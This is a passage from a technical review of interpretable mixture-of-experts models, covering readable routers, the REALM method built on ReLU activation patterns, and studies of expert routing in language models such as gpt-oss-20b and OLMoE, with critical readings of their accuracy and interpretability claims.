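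Different experts can have different rules for the same answer. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rules include a solid belly pattern, another's a multicoloured back and a third's grey legs. A single logic model produced the same generic rule for every warbler. But each expert is itself a small neural network that computes its answer from the concepts, and the rule is a summary of that computation, written afterwards. To produce the rule, the method starts with the concepts that have the most weight and adds more until they are enough to reproduce the expert's answer.

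The rules can still help people find mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures with misleading backgrounds. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water and 67% of those on land. The rule for a misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest". The team retrained the network to ignore backgrounds and repeated the whole procedure. The experts then recognised 89% to 91% of waterbirds, both on water and on land.

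### Does dividing the model reduce its accuracy?

Ghosh and colleagues state that their method "does not hurt the performance" of the opaque model. The table below gives accuracy for birds and animals, and AUC for the medical tasks. "One logic model" is a post-hoc bottleneck that uses the same kind of logic network for every input.

| Task | Opaque model | One logic model | Experts alone (coverage) | Experts and residual |
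|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200), ResNet-101 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 (90%) | 0.84 |
| Birds (CUB-200), vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 (95%) | 0.90 |
| Animals, ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 (91%) | 0.86 |
| Animals, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 (94%) | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 (90%) | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, SIIM-ISIC | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.84 (94%) | 0.82 |
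| Fluid in the chest, X-rays | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 (98%) | 0.86 |

The statement is based on comparing the opaque model with the experts alone. That comparison is uneven because the opaque model is scored on every image, while the experts' score leaves out the images that went to the residual network, which are the hardest. A hospital that used the method would have to diagnose all its patients, so the relevant scores are those in the last column. They are 2 to 5 points below the opaque model's on every task. For birds with ResNet-101, the error rate rises by a third, from 12% to 16%.

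Even on the images they cover, the experts probably lose more accuracy than the table shows. With ResNet-101, they cover 90 of every 100 test images and classify 86% of those correctly, or about 77. The whole system gets 84 right, so the residual network must get nearly 7 of the other 10. Ghosh and colleagues found that the original opaque model does about as badly on such images. If the two are equally accurate there, the whole 4-point gap between the opaque model and the full system comes from the 90 images the experts cover. On those, the opaque model would be about 4.4 points more accurate than the experts, compared with 2 points in the table. This calculation doesn't work for AUC, which compares pairs of patients who may have gone to different experts.

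Dividing the inputs usually works better than using one readable model for everything. The full system beats the single logic model on five of the seven tasks, including by 9 points on one of the skin datasets. It does worse on animals with the vision transformer and on HAM10000, although the HAM10000 difference is within the margin of error.

Another alternative is a post-hoc bottleneck with a residual that corrects every prediction. It scored higher than the full system on six of the seven tasks. But its residual lets information bypass the concepts for every image, whereas route, interpret, repeat uses its residual network for only 2% to 10% of images. For the rest, a user knows that the prediction came from an expert that received only concept values, though those values may leak extra information, as in any concept bottleneck.

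### When the router does the predicting

High coverage is of little use if the readable experts contribute little to the answer. In the soft tree, each leaf holds a fixed answer, so the prediction for a given input depends entirely on the routing. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" because they ignore the input, but they at least present the routing as the explanation. If the router is opaque, it can determine the answer in ways that a person can't see by reading the experts.

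The risk is greatest when the router has information that the experts lack. De Santis and colleagues use readable formulas over concepts as experts, but their router is a neural network that takes the raw input. If the only concepts are "fur" and "tail", one expert could label every furry animal a cat and another could label every furry animal a dog. The router can then use the photograph to choose the expert that gives the right answer. The mixture could be perfectly accurate, but "it has fur" would not explain why it labeled an animal a cat.

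De Santis and colleagues tried one to five experts and found that using more than one recovered accuracy when the list of concepts was incomplete. Part of the reason may be that the choice of expert itself carries information about the image. A firm choice among five experts can carry about 2.3 bits, more than enough to tell a cat from a dog. They acknowledge that the selector is a black box, which limits what a user can learn about when and why the model uses each expert.

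The experts themselves can be both simple and accurate. In one test, the mixture learned to predict a pendulum's horizontal position from a picture using the formula 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the pendulum's angle. Its average error was 0.46, the same as that of a mixture of small neural networks whose formulas were over 100 times as long.

The selectors in "Route, Interpret, Repeat" take only concept values as input, so they cannot add information that those values don't contain. But the selectors are also neural networks, so the rule an expert used to classify a warbler does not show why the selector sent the bird to that expert.

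An expert can also learn the wrong formula when the router is opaque. Ismail and colleagues made artificial data in which the correct answer was one of three features, depending on the region. Each expert gave the most weight to the right feature when the router was readable, but with an opaque router, one expert gave the most weight to a feature that was irrelevant in its region.

Cheng and colleagues test how much the router contributes to predictions by replacing each expert with a constant, such as the average outcome of its training cases. Any accuracy above guessing must then come from the routing. When they did this to their own model, performance fell on all six datasets, so the experts also contributed.

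However, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the router can be ignored. For example, a stairway light might be on when exactly one of two switches is up. A router could look at the second switch and choose between the rules "on if the first switch is up" and "on if the first switch is down". If the four combinations of switch positions are equally common, replacing the rules with constants reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing. But nobody could predict the light without knowing which rule the router chose, so a mixture like this is readable only if its router is readable too.

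### Mixtures with readable routers

Several recent designs make the router readable. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) uses a router that scores each expert with a weighted sum of the features. The experts are a shallow decision tree, a linear classifier and a quadratic formula, so each region can have the kind of rule that suits it.

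They compared this mixture with random forests, which are opaque, on eight real datasets. With the better of two tree depths chosen for each dataset, the mixture was at most 2 points less accurate than the forest on six of them, and sometimes more accurate. It was 5 points less accurate on the wine dataset and 7 points less accurate on the sonar dataset. Those two have only about 200 rows each, and the sonar results varied widely between runs. On income data, the mixture scored 85.0% and the forest only 78.9%. An earlier mixture made entirely of trees scored 84.9%, so the forest may have been poorly tuned.

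Some of these mixtures rely almost entirely on one expert. The router sent 90% of the income data to the linear classifier and all of another dataset to the decision tree. When one expert handled more than 90% of the inputs, Chatterjee and colleagues also trained it alone and reported the better of the two scores, which slightly favours their method. Some experts are also hard to read. In the sonar task, the router sent two thirds of the inputs to the quadratic formula, which can have 1,830 squares and products for each class because there are 60 features.

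*SMoSE*, a 2025 method for continuous control tasks, combines shallow readable controllers with a readable router, then distils the routing into decision trees. It narrows but does not close the gap with opaque controllers. Cheng and colleagues also cite a November 2025 design by Schwab and Schneider that uses a soft decision tree to route inputs to additive networks. A person can plot the experts' curves, but if every node of the tree weighs all the features, the routing is as hard to follow as in Frosst and Hinton's tree.

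A readable router can also direct inputs to opaque experts. In *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts* (2025), people sort the features into named topics, and the model chooses which topics to use for each case. It is about as accurate as opaque models. The user can see which topics the model used but not how it used them, because a small neural network handles each topic.

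Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a readable router can perform nearly as well as an opaque one. Their modes normally come from a neural network's activation patterns. When they used a weighted sum of features to route inputs instead, performance fell by at most 1.6% on any of the six datasets and improved slightly on two.

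## Can a network's own activation patterns supply explicit modes?

Networks built from ReLU units divide their inputs into modes without being designed to. A unit is on when it outputs a positive number and off when it outputs zero. This switching is the only nonlinear part of the computation, so the network applies a single linear formula to all inputs that turn on the same units.

Suppose a network with two units predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the temperature t in degrees Celsius:

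rentals = 10 + 4·max(0, t − 5) − 6·max(0, t − 25)

| Temperature | First unit | Second unit | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5° | Off | Off | 10 |
| 5° to 25° | On | Off | 4t − 10 |
| Above 25° | On | On | 140 − 2t |

Two units have four possible on/off patterns, but only three occur, because no temperature is both below 5° and above 25°. A person can read this network as three rules. Rentals stay flat below 5°, rise by 4 per degree between 5° and 25°, and fall by 2 per degree above 25°.

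The same reduction works for networks with several layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) write the formula for a region r as f(x) = A_r x + D_r. To find A_r, they delete the weights of every unit that is off and multiply the remaining weight matrices together. The resulting formula reproduces the network's prediction exactly, whereas LIME and SHAP only estimate it. They suggest using the formula to calculate how the prediction would change if a feature changed, but that works only while the input stays in the same region. For example, the bicycle formula at 24° is 4t − 10, which gives 110 rentals at 30°, while the network gives 80.

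### Too many regions to read

The largest network that Barua and colleagues used for tabular data had only 28 hidden units, but these have about 268 million possible on/off patterns. Most never occur, but the number that can occur grows quickly with depth. For a network with p inputs and L hidden layers of at most n units each, this number is at most on the order of n^(pL). With 8 inputs and 100 units per layer, each extra layer multiplies this bound by 10¹⁶. Barua and colleagues consider it impractical to list every region except in very small networks, so their method finds the formula for one input at a time.

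Cheng and colleagues point out that a trained network may have almost as many activation patterns as examples. Each loan applicant would then have a separate formula. The formula would be correct, but nobody could check it against similar applicants or learn a general rule from it.

A readable version therefore has to merge many regions into a few modes, and each merger replaces several exact formulas with one approximate one. In the bicycle example, merging the two warmer regions would produce a single straight line that misses the peak at 25°.

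### Earlier mixtures guided by a network

The statistician Jia Li has co-written three successive methods for merging regions. Seo, Lin and Li (2021), in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the first, known as MLM. It starts from a trained opaque network and has four steps:

1. Group the numbers that each layer produces. Training examples that share a group at every layer form a cell.
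2. Fit a linear formula to each cell, using its real examples and 100 artificial ones that the network labels.
3. Merge cells whose formulas make similar predictions, and fit one formula to each merged cell. These are the modes.
4. Assign a new input to modes by comparing its features with those typical of each mode.

The last step doesn't use the network. Seo and colleagues could have run each new input through the network to find the right mode, but then the routing would have been as hard to follow as the network itself.

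On hourly records from a bicycle-sharing system, a mixture with 150 modes had a root-mean-square error of 66.7 rentals, compared with 47.6 for the network and 140.3 for a single regression formula. On California house values, a mixture with 30 modes had an error of 0.584, compared with 0.517 for the network and 0.727 for a single linear formula. The mixtures thus closed 79% of the gap between the single formula and the network on the bicycle data and 68% on the house data.

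The California formulas showed that older houses were worth more near the coast and less inland, a pattern that a single formula would miss. But the modes were hard to describe. One rule for part of the largest mode had conditions on seven features, including a house age outside the range of 3.5 to 27.5 years. In the bicycle data, many modes contained so few examples that predicting with them was much like copying the most similar past hour.

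*Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net* (Seo and Li, 2024) replaced the separate grouping steps with training. An opaque network first learns to sort inputs into modes while a linear expert for each mode learns to predict the answer. A linear gate then learns to reproduce the sorting, and the experts are trained again with the gate as their router. The final model consists only of the gate and the experts.

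Seo and Li also report results for the version with the opaque router, which show how the linear gate affects performance. On handwritten digits, the AUC was 0.999 with either router. The linear gate lowered it from 0.927 to 0.901 on photographs of flowers and from 0.859 to 0.775 on CIFAR-10. On two small medical tables, it raised the AUC by 4.1 points on one and lowered it by 3.7 on the other. Seo and Li call the average difference negligible, at about 2 points over the five datasets, but the drop on CIFAR-10 is more than 8 points.

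### How REALM builds its modes

Both earlier methods group the exact numbers inside a network, so they can put two inputs in different modes even when the inputs have the same on/off pattern and the network uses the same formula for both. REALM, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in September 2026, groups the on/off patterns instead.

In the first stage, a deep teacher network trains a student with a single wide layer. For tables, the teacher has hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the student has one layer of 256. When the output is a quantity, the student minimises

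0.7(student − teacher)² + 0.3(student − truth)²

averaged over the training examples. A shallow student generally has far fewer regions than a deep teacher, though still too many to read. With the eight features of the California data, a standard counting formula allows 256 units to form more than 400 trillion regions. The training set has only 13,209 examples, so almost all of those regions would be empty, but nearly every example could still have its own.

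The second stage freezes the student and sorts its patterns, each a string of 256 zeros and ones, into K modes. Each mode has a centre, which is a typical pattern. The distance Dₖ measures how far an input's pattern is from centre k, with extra weight on units that are on for that input. The mode's share of the input is

πₖ = exp(−βDₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βDⱼ)

where β controls how decisive the sorting is. Suppose there are two modes, at distances of 0.10 and 0.15. With β = 1, the nearer one gets a share of 51%, so the prediction would blend two formulas almost equally. With β = 150, the highest value that Cheng and colleagues allowed for tables, it gets 99.9%. Training starts with β = 1 and raises it gradually.

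In the third stage, REALM fits a linear expert for each mode. Its prediction is the sum of the experts' outputs, weighted by their shares. The experts learn from the true answers. If a mode in tabular data has too few examples, the method adds artificial ones labelled by the teacher. Finally, the explanatory gate, also linear, learns to predict an input's mode from its features.

Cheng and colleagues checked the grouping on an artificial surface made of five flat pieces. REALM's modes followed the true boundaries more closely than those of the two earlier methods, and MLM missed almost all of two pieces. The surface had only two features, so this test was much easier than one on a real dataset.

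### Results on tables and images

These are the averages over five runs on three tables. Lower is better for the two errors, and higher is better for AUC.

| Model | Bicycle rentals (error) | California house values (error) | Forest type (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| REALM | 142.3 (50 modes) | 0.608 (150 modes) | 0.963 (30 modes) |
| Student | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
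| Teacher | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| XGBoost | 89.4 | 0.461 | 0.986 |

REALM's error is 59% higher than the teacher's on bicycle rentals and 18% higher on house values. On the Covertype forest data, the chance of ranking a pair of cases in the wrong order rises from 0.5% to 3.7%.

Distilling the teacher into a shallow student causes at most an eighth of this loss on any of the three tables, so a network with one hidden layer can be almost as accurate as a deeper one here. The student is still opaque, though, and the rest of the loss arises when modes and linear experts replace it, because making it readable requires merging its regions.

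The losses are smaller on images. REALM nearly matches the teacher on handwritten digits. On flower photographs, the student's AUC is higher than the teacher's, and REALM keeps part of that advantage. It also does better than SEE-Net on the digits, the flowers and CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues conclude that readability reduces accuracy only a little on images. However, their image teachers were small networks with two convolutional layers, which are much easier to match than a leading image model, and the flower test used only 551 photographs.

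Cheng and colleagues also describe REALM as the strongest interpretable model on all three tables, but some of its rivals' results look suspiciously poor. In their tests, MLM's average error on bicycle rentals was 823, four times that of a single linear formula, whereas Seo and colleagues had reported 66.7. An additive model had an error of 241, compared with 101 in the earlier paper. The scores are not directly comparable, because the two papers encode the hour and month differently and the newer one's opaque network has nearly twice the error of the older one's. It is fairer to compare each mixture with its own network. MLM's error was 40% higher than its network's on bicycle rentals and 13% higher on house values, both smaller increases than REALM's.

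### Does REALM need the network's own modes?

The test with constant experts showed that REALM's linear formulas contribute to its predictions. Without them, the results also varied more from run to run on four of the six datasets.

Using the readable gate as the router and refitting the experts reduced performance most on the flower photographs (by 1.6%) and slightly improved it on bicycle rentals and house values.

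The California result is surprising because the gate identified the original modes with an AUC of only 0.738. Using it as the router must have moved many houses to different modes, yet the mixture was no less accurate once the experts had adapted. Accuracy on this dataset therefore does not seem to depend on reproducing the student's modes closely.

A useful further test would build modes by grouping the features directly, without a network, and fit the same kind of experts to them. If that mixture were as accurate, the activation patterns would add little. Cheng and colleagues' ablations do not include this comparison.

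### How many modes?

Adding modes improves the fit but makes the assignment of inputs to modes less stable. Cheng and colleagues analyse this in an idealised model with a linear router and random noise in the features. They show that the chance of a switch is at most

exp(−½(s − √(2 ln(K − 1)))²)

provided that s is larger than the square root. Otherwise the bound guarantees nothing. Here s is the winning mode's lead over the runner-up, divided by twice the product of the noise level and a limit on the size of the router's weights. A clear lead makes a switch less likely, and noise or a large K weakens the guarantee.

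For example, if s = 5, the chance of a switch is at most 1.5% with 10 modes and 19% with 150. The true chance may be much lower. The calculation holds s fixed, but adding modes to a real model may change the lead.

A larger K also leaves less data for each expert. The California training set provides 88 examples per mode when spread evenly over 150 modes. Cheng and colleagues set a minimum of 100 for this dataset, so many experts learned partly from artificial examples. In the idealised model, a feature's true weight has to grow in proportion to √K to guarantee that the method detects it. Going from 10 to 150 modes almost quadruples the required weight.

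The experiments only partly fit this picture. On bicycle rentals, the error was lowest with 10 modes, at 134.7, and rose as the number increased. The main results used 50 modes to match the earlier methods' settings, so a model with 10 would have been more readable and at least as accurate. On house values and forest types, accuracy kept improving up to 200 modes. With more modes, accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 and the flowers and hardly changed on the digits.

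### Can a person read the result?

A single REALM prediction on tabular data is fairly easy to read. One expert usually has nearly all the weight, so a person can look at one formula. For a California house, that formula has eight coefficients and a constant.

Reading the whole model is much harder. The 150 California experts contain 1,350 numbers, and their gate has another 1,350, although training sets many of the gate's weights to zero. The opaque student has 2,561 numbers. The mixture arranges its numbers in a form people know how to interpret, but it is not a shorter description of the function.

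The experts also use almost every feature. In the largest mode of each dataset, they keep an average of 17.3 of the 19 bicycle features, all 8 housing features and all 54 forest features. The theory about recovering the right features assumes that only a few matter in each mode, so it offers little support for the formulas REALM produced.

A feature's weight can also have opposite signs in different modes. In one California mode, house age has a weight of +0.74, so greater age raises the predicted value, while in another its weight is −0.33. A buyer who wants to know why age counts against a house needs to know why the house belongs to the second mode, and the gate explains that poorly. When the gate becomes the router, its weights do determine each expert's share of the prediction, but an uncertain gate can still divide the prediction among several experts.

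The gate describes the original modes much better on the other tables, with an AUC of 0.988 for bicycle rentals and 1.000 for forest types.

On images, the experts are linear in features that the student learned, not in pixels. For CIFAR-10, a layer of filters scans the image, and taking each filter's strongest response gives 384 numbers, so an expert has 3,840 weights for the ten classes. A reader may learn that filter 31 favours one mode over another, but the filter doesn't correspond to a named feature. Cheng and colleagues show where filters respond. Some respond to the outline of a car or to its windscreen, while others respond mainly to the background.

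People described the modes after training, based on sample images. For example, one mode contains slanted 1s and another thin upright ones, and some CIFAR-10 modes separate close-ups of dogs' heads from full-body shots. Nothing in the model ties a mode to "slanted" in the way that a concept bottleneck ties a unit to "wing colour". Seo and Li acknowledge the same limit in SEE-Net, which needs features that are already interpretable, and they found such features hard to define for the small CIFAR-10 images.

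### Accuracy close to the teacher's is not fidelity

The results on tabular data do not support the idea that a set of linear modes can mirror an opaque network without loss. The image results are more encouraging for accuracy, but they don't show that REALM gives the same answers as its teacher, because Cheng and colleagues compare each model only with the ground truth.

The root-mean-square difference between two models' predictions is at least the difference between their errors and at most the sum. On the bicycle data, REALM's predictions therefore differ from the teacher's by between 53 and 232 rentals an hour. Even if both errors had been 89.5, the predictions could have differed by anything from 0 to 179.

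REALM's training gives another reason not to assume high fidelity. The student learns mainly from the teacher, but the experts that make the final predictions learn mostly from the true answers. Where the teacher is wrong, training pushes the experts away from it, which helps accuracy but lowers fidelity.

Seo and colleagues measured the difference between their mixture's predictions and the network's on the bicycle data, and found that it shrank as they allowed more groups per layer. A similar test of REALM would compare its outputs with the teacher's on new examples. It would also need a control like Stanton and colleagues', in this case a second REALM model distilled from a different teacher.

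## Are the routers and experts inside language models readable?

Cheng and colleagues had to add modes and a router to a network, but many large language models already have routers and experts. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten top-ranked models with published architectures were all mixtures of experts.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. In an ordinary (dense) model, part of each layer is a feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, the experts, and handles a token in three steps:

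1. The router multiplies the token's numbers x by a table of weights, which gives each expert i a score hᵢ.
2. It converts the scores into shares, gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ), and selects the k experts with the largest shares.
3. Only those experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share.

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. With k = 2, only the first two run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and runs 4 for each token, while OLMoE-1B-7B, an open research model, has 64 and runs 8.

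Mixture-of-experts models are designed for efficiency. They can use as little as 2% to 15% of their parameters on each input (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*), so a model can grow much larger with little extra computing per token. Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty, which discourages the router from relying on a few experts, but it does not require each expert to specialize in a subject.

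### Why experts don't divide text by subject

The router computes a weighted sum, which is readable when its inputs are named features such as income or age. In OLMoE, the inputs are about 2,000 unnamed numbers, and gpt-oss-20b has more. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that tokens with similar numbers go to similar experts, so any specialisation comes from how the model represents text. When different models answered the same question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than when they answered unrelated questions.

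Early studies of multilingual models found experts that mostly processed particular languages. But *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reviews later work on general-purpose models, which found only a weak match between routing and human subject areas. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 collections, including computer code and scientific papers, through gpt-oss-20b. Most experts received code and other material roughly in proportion to its share of the whole. If experts had specialised by collection, a few would have received most of the code.

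Lasy and colleagues propose the "superposed specialisation hypothesis", which holds that each expert serves several narrow, unrelated topics. Text contains far more topics than a layer has experts, so topics have to share experts. Unrelated topics interfere less when they share an expert because they rarely appear together. Load balancing may also contribute. If a training batch is mostly medical text, the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to spread medical tokens over many experts.

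To test this, the team sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning, then took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. They would all fall into one group if the expert had a single narrow subject, and into about 16.6 if they were chosen at random. On average, the experts' features were therefore mixed, but less so than a random choice. A broad subject such as medicine could span several groups, so the test is stronger evidence against narrow specialists than against broad ones.

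### How RouterInterp explains routing

Lasy and colleagues built on this hypothesis with RouterInterp, a method that produces a written description of when the router selects each expert. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the numbers representing a token into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active. Each entry, or feature, tends to respond to something a person can recognise. For gpt-oss-20b, the list has 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active per token.

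The method first finds up to 45 features that help an expert get selected. It estimates how much each one adds to the expert's margin, which is the expert's score minus the score it has to beat. If an expert scores 1.2 and has to beat 1.0, removing a feature that contributes 0.5 would mean the expert is no longer selected. The method then collects passages in which a feature is active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it didn't. Finally, a language model compares these passages and writes a description of the expert. One expert's description covered both C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

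A second language model tests the description on 100 new passages. In 15 of them the router sent at least one token to the expert, and in 85 it sent none. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall R (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The team compared RouterInterp with a list of the 100 tokens that most often go to each expert. It also tested the method from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which labels an expert using the 20 passages where that expert's output is largest.

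| Method | gpt-oss-20b (mean F1) | OLMoE-1B-7B (mean F1) |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp is clearly the best of these methods, but its descriptions miss many true cases. On gpt-oss-20b, a version with nearly the same F1 had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. In 100 passages with 15 true cases, that version would find about 10 of them and raise about 11 false alarms.

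Some of the loss comes from putting the features into words. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier predicted routing from the active features themselves with an F1 of 0.73, while RouterInterp's descriptions scored 0.46. The tests differed, since the classifier judged single tokens and used every active feature. Longer descriptions help only slightly. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to each description and 0.03 to its score.

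The test also leaves out the hardest cases, because the 85 negative passages never use the expert. The score therefore doesn't show whether a description predicts which tokens within a passage go to the expert. The test also scores each expert separately, although the router in gpt-oss-20b picks one of 35,960 possible sets of four. RouterInterp is a post-hoc explanation, because rewriting a description doesn't change the model. Even a perfect score would only show that people can predict when an expert runs.

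### Labels for what an expert does

Herbst and colleagues come closer to measuring what an expert does, because they rank passages by the size of the expert's contribution, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, where gᵢ is the share the router gives the expert and ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. The router's preferred expert can have almost no effect if its output is small. For example, an expert with a share of 0.4 and an output of length 0.1 contributes 0.04, while one with a share of 0.1 and an output of length 5 contributes 0.5.

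They conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Most of their labels had an F1 above 0.8, but half of their test passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. They also drew the positives from each expert's strongest contributions and accepted rough matches. On Lasy and colleagues' stricter test, 19% of this method's labels for OLMoE scored zero. A label can correctly describe an expert's strongest use and still miss most of the times the expert runs.

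Herbst and colleagues also used the labels to write sentences in which an expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". They tested 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert contributed most to the expected word or ranked in the top eight of 64. But the router selects only eight experts for each token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran. The expert didn't run in 80% of sentences written for other experts, which is unremarkable because an expert would not run on 87.5% of tokens if the router used all 64 equally. Ranking first is better evidence, though the team didn't remove experts to see whether the prediction changed.

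### Following a token's path

Ye and colleagues agree that single experts are mixed, and look instead at a token's path, the sequence of top-scoring experts across layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it marked a data type in Python, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. In gpt-oss-20b, "overseas" and two Chinese words of similar meaning shared a path through nine middle layers.

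The team also explains that routing ignores much of what a token contains because a router with 32 experts can respond to at most 32 independent directions in the token's numbers. Changes outside these directions cannot affect its choice. In the middle layers, information about the token's language, exact word and position lies mostly outside them.

Paths are more specific than experts, but there are far more of them. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, and the on/off patterns of ReLU networks have the same problem. A path also leaves out three of the four experts that process each token in gpt-oss-20b. The evidence that paths are readable consists mainly of examples. In a related test on groups of tokens, at least 95% of groups passed an automated check for interpretability, but so did groups built from numbers that have no effect on the router. Most of those latter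 groups simply repeated one word.

### Monet's 262,144 experts

If experts are mixed because there are too few of them, adding more might help. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, trained language models with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing them all separately would take too much memory, so one version of Monet stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and can pair any first half i with any second half j:

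Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ a(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here U and V are weights, b and c are constants, and a is a simple nonlinear function. The number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts. A second, more accurate version splits each expert into left and right halves instead.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models built on the LLaMA architecture, all trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks for the more accurate version of Monet, with either zero or five examples in the prompt.

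| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Monet is 0.6 to 1.7 points less accurate in every comparison, despite having 8% to 10% more parameters. The loss is small but consistent.

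Park and colleagues judged readability partly by looking at the tokens that activate an expert. One expert responded to the names of US states, and separate experts responded to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and in "Bayesian". They also prompted a version of the model to describe its own experts. For an expert that responded to "cartilage", its description was a thin, protective membrane, which is only loosely right.

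Removing experts gave stronger evidence. In a version trained on code, deleting the experts associated with Python reduced the success rate by 30.6 points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 points on problems in five other languages. This shows that the model uses the group to solve Python problems, but not what any one expert computes. A reader would also have many experts to examine. In sample output that Park and colleagues published with their code, the word "County" activated 102 experts and "of" activated 11.

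### MoE-X and the chess test

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) kept the number of experts at eight, with two running per token, and tried to make the units inside them readable. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU units, most of which stay off for any given token. Its router estimates how many units each expert would turn on and picks the experts with the fewest. An average of about 166 units were active with ReLU, compared with about 4,091 with a common alternative.

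They trained small models on chess games, where the board position provides a known answer. Coverage measures how well the best single unit detects each property of the position, and reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the board. All the models used the same number of active parameters.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 style) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
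| Monet (first and second halves) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X was the most readable by both measures, with no loss of accuracy. Monet was less readable than the dense model, which conflicts with Park and colleagues' conclusion and shows how much the result depends on the test. Most of MoE-X's gain over the ordinary mixture-of-experts model came from ReLU, which alone raised the reconstruction score to 0.829. The special router added only 0.011, and it selects for few active units, so its choices need not be understandable to people.

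On ordinary text, MoE-X had lower perplexity than GPT-2, but it used 45% to 57% more active parameters. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size is a fairer comparison. The small MoE-X had higher perplexity than that model on three of four test sets, including 19.4 against 18.4 on web text. The larger MoE-X had higher perplexity than its counterpart on two of the four. In an automated test of how well short descriptions predicted when units were active, the small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder applied to GPT-2, and the larger one did better.

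### Which expert ran, and what did it compute?

Gao, Meng and colleagues describe routing as a "clear and traceable computational pathway". The trace is faithful, since changing the selection of experts changes the computation. For gpt-oss-20b, the trace is 96 expert numbers per token, four for each of 24 layers. An entry such as "layer 9, expert 17" shows which weights ran, but not what they did.

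A router can also be designed so that part of each choice can be traced exactly to earlier layers. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) gives the routers 128 extra numbers that the experts never see. Each layer adds to these numbers, so a ledger can divide their effect on a later choice among the earlier layers. If they raise expert A's score by 0.9 relative to expert B's, the ledger might attribute 0.6 to layer 3 and 0.3 to layer 7. In two models of about 1.4 billion parameters, this took less than 1% more computing and changed perplexity by +0.19% and −0.06%. However, the ledger leaves out the effect of the router's ordinary input, and neither the extra numbers nor the experts have descriptive labels.

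Very small experts make the computation itself easier to read. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses experts that can each add only one fixed list of numbers, at varying strength. Comparing that list with the model's vocabulary shows which words the expert promotes directly, but not how later layers use the result. The choice of experts also depends heavily on context, as 86% of the experts used were different when the same token appeared in a different context.

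Routing alone therefore shows which experts ran, without extra work, but doesn't make a language model readable. Designs that make the experts themselves easier to read have come close to the accuracy of ordinary models, although Monet was slightly less accurate at every size and MoE-X had mixed results against an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Lasy and colleagues note that designs with very large numbers of experts use more than is efficient for a given amount of computing, which may be a further drawback.

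## Can a sparse, readable network stand in for a dense language model?

A record of which experts ran does not show what they computed, partly because the units inside an expert have so many connections. In a dense language model, almost every unit has a nonzero weight to every number that represents a token, so tracing one unit can mean following thousands of weights. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced language models in which up to 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections.

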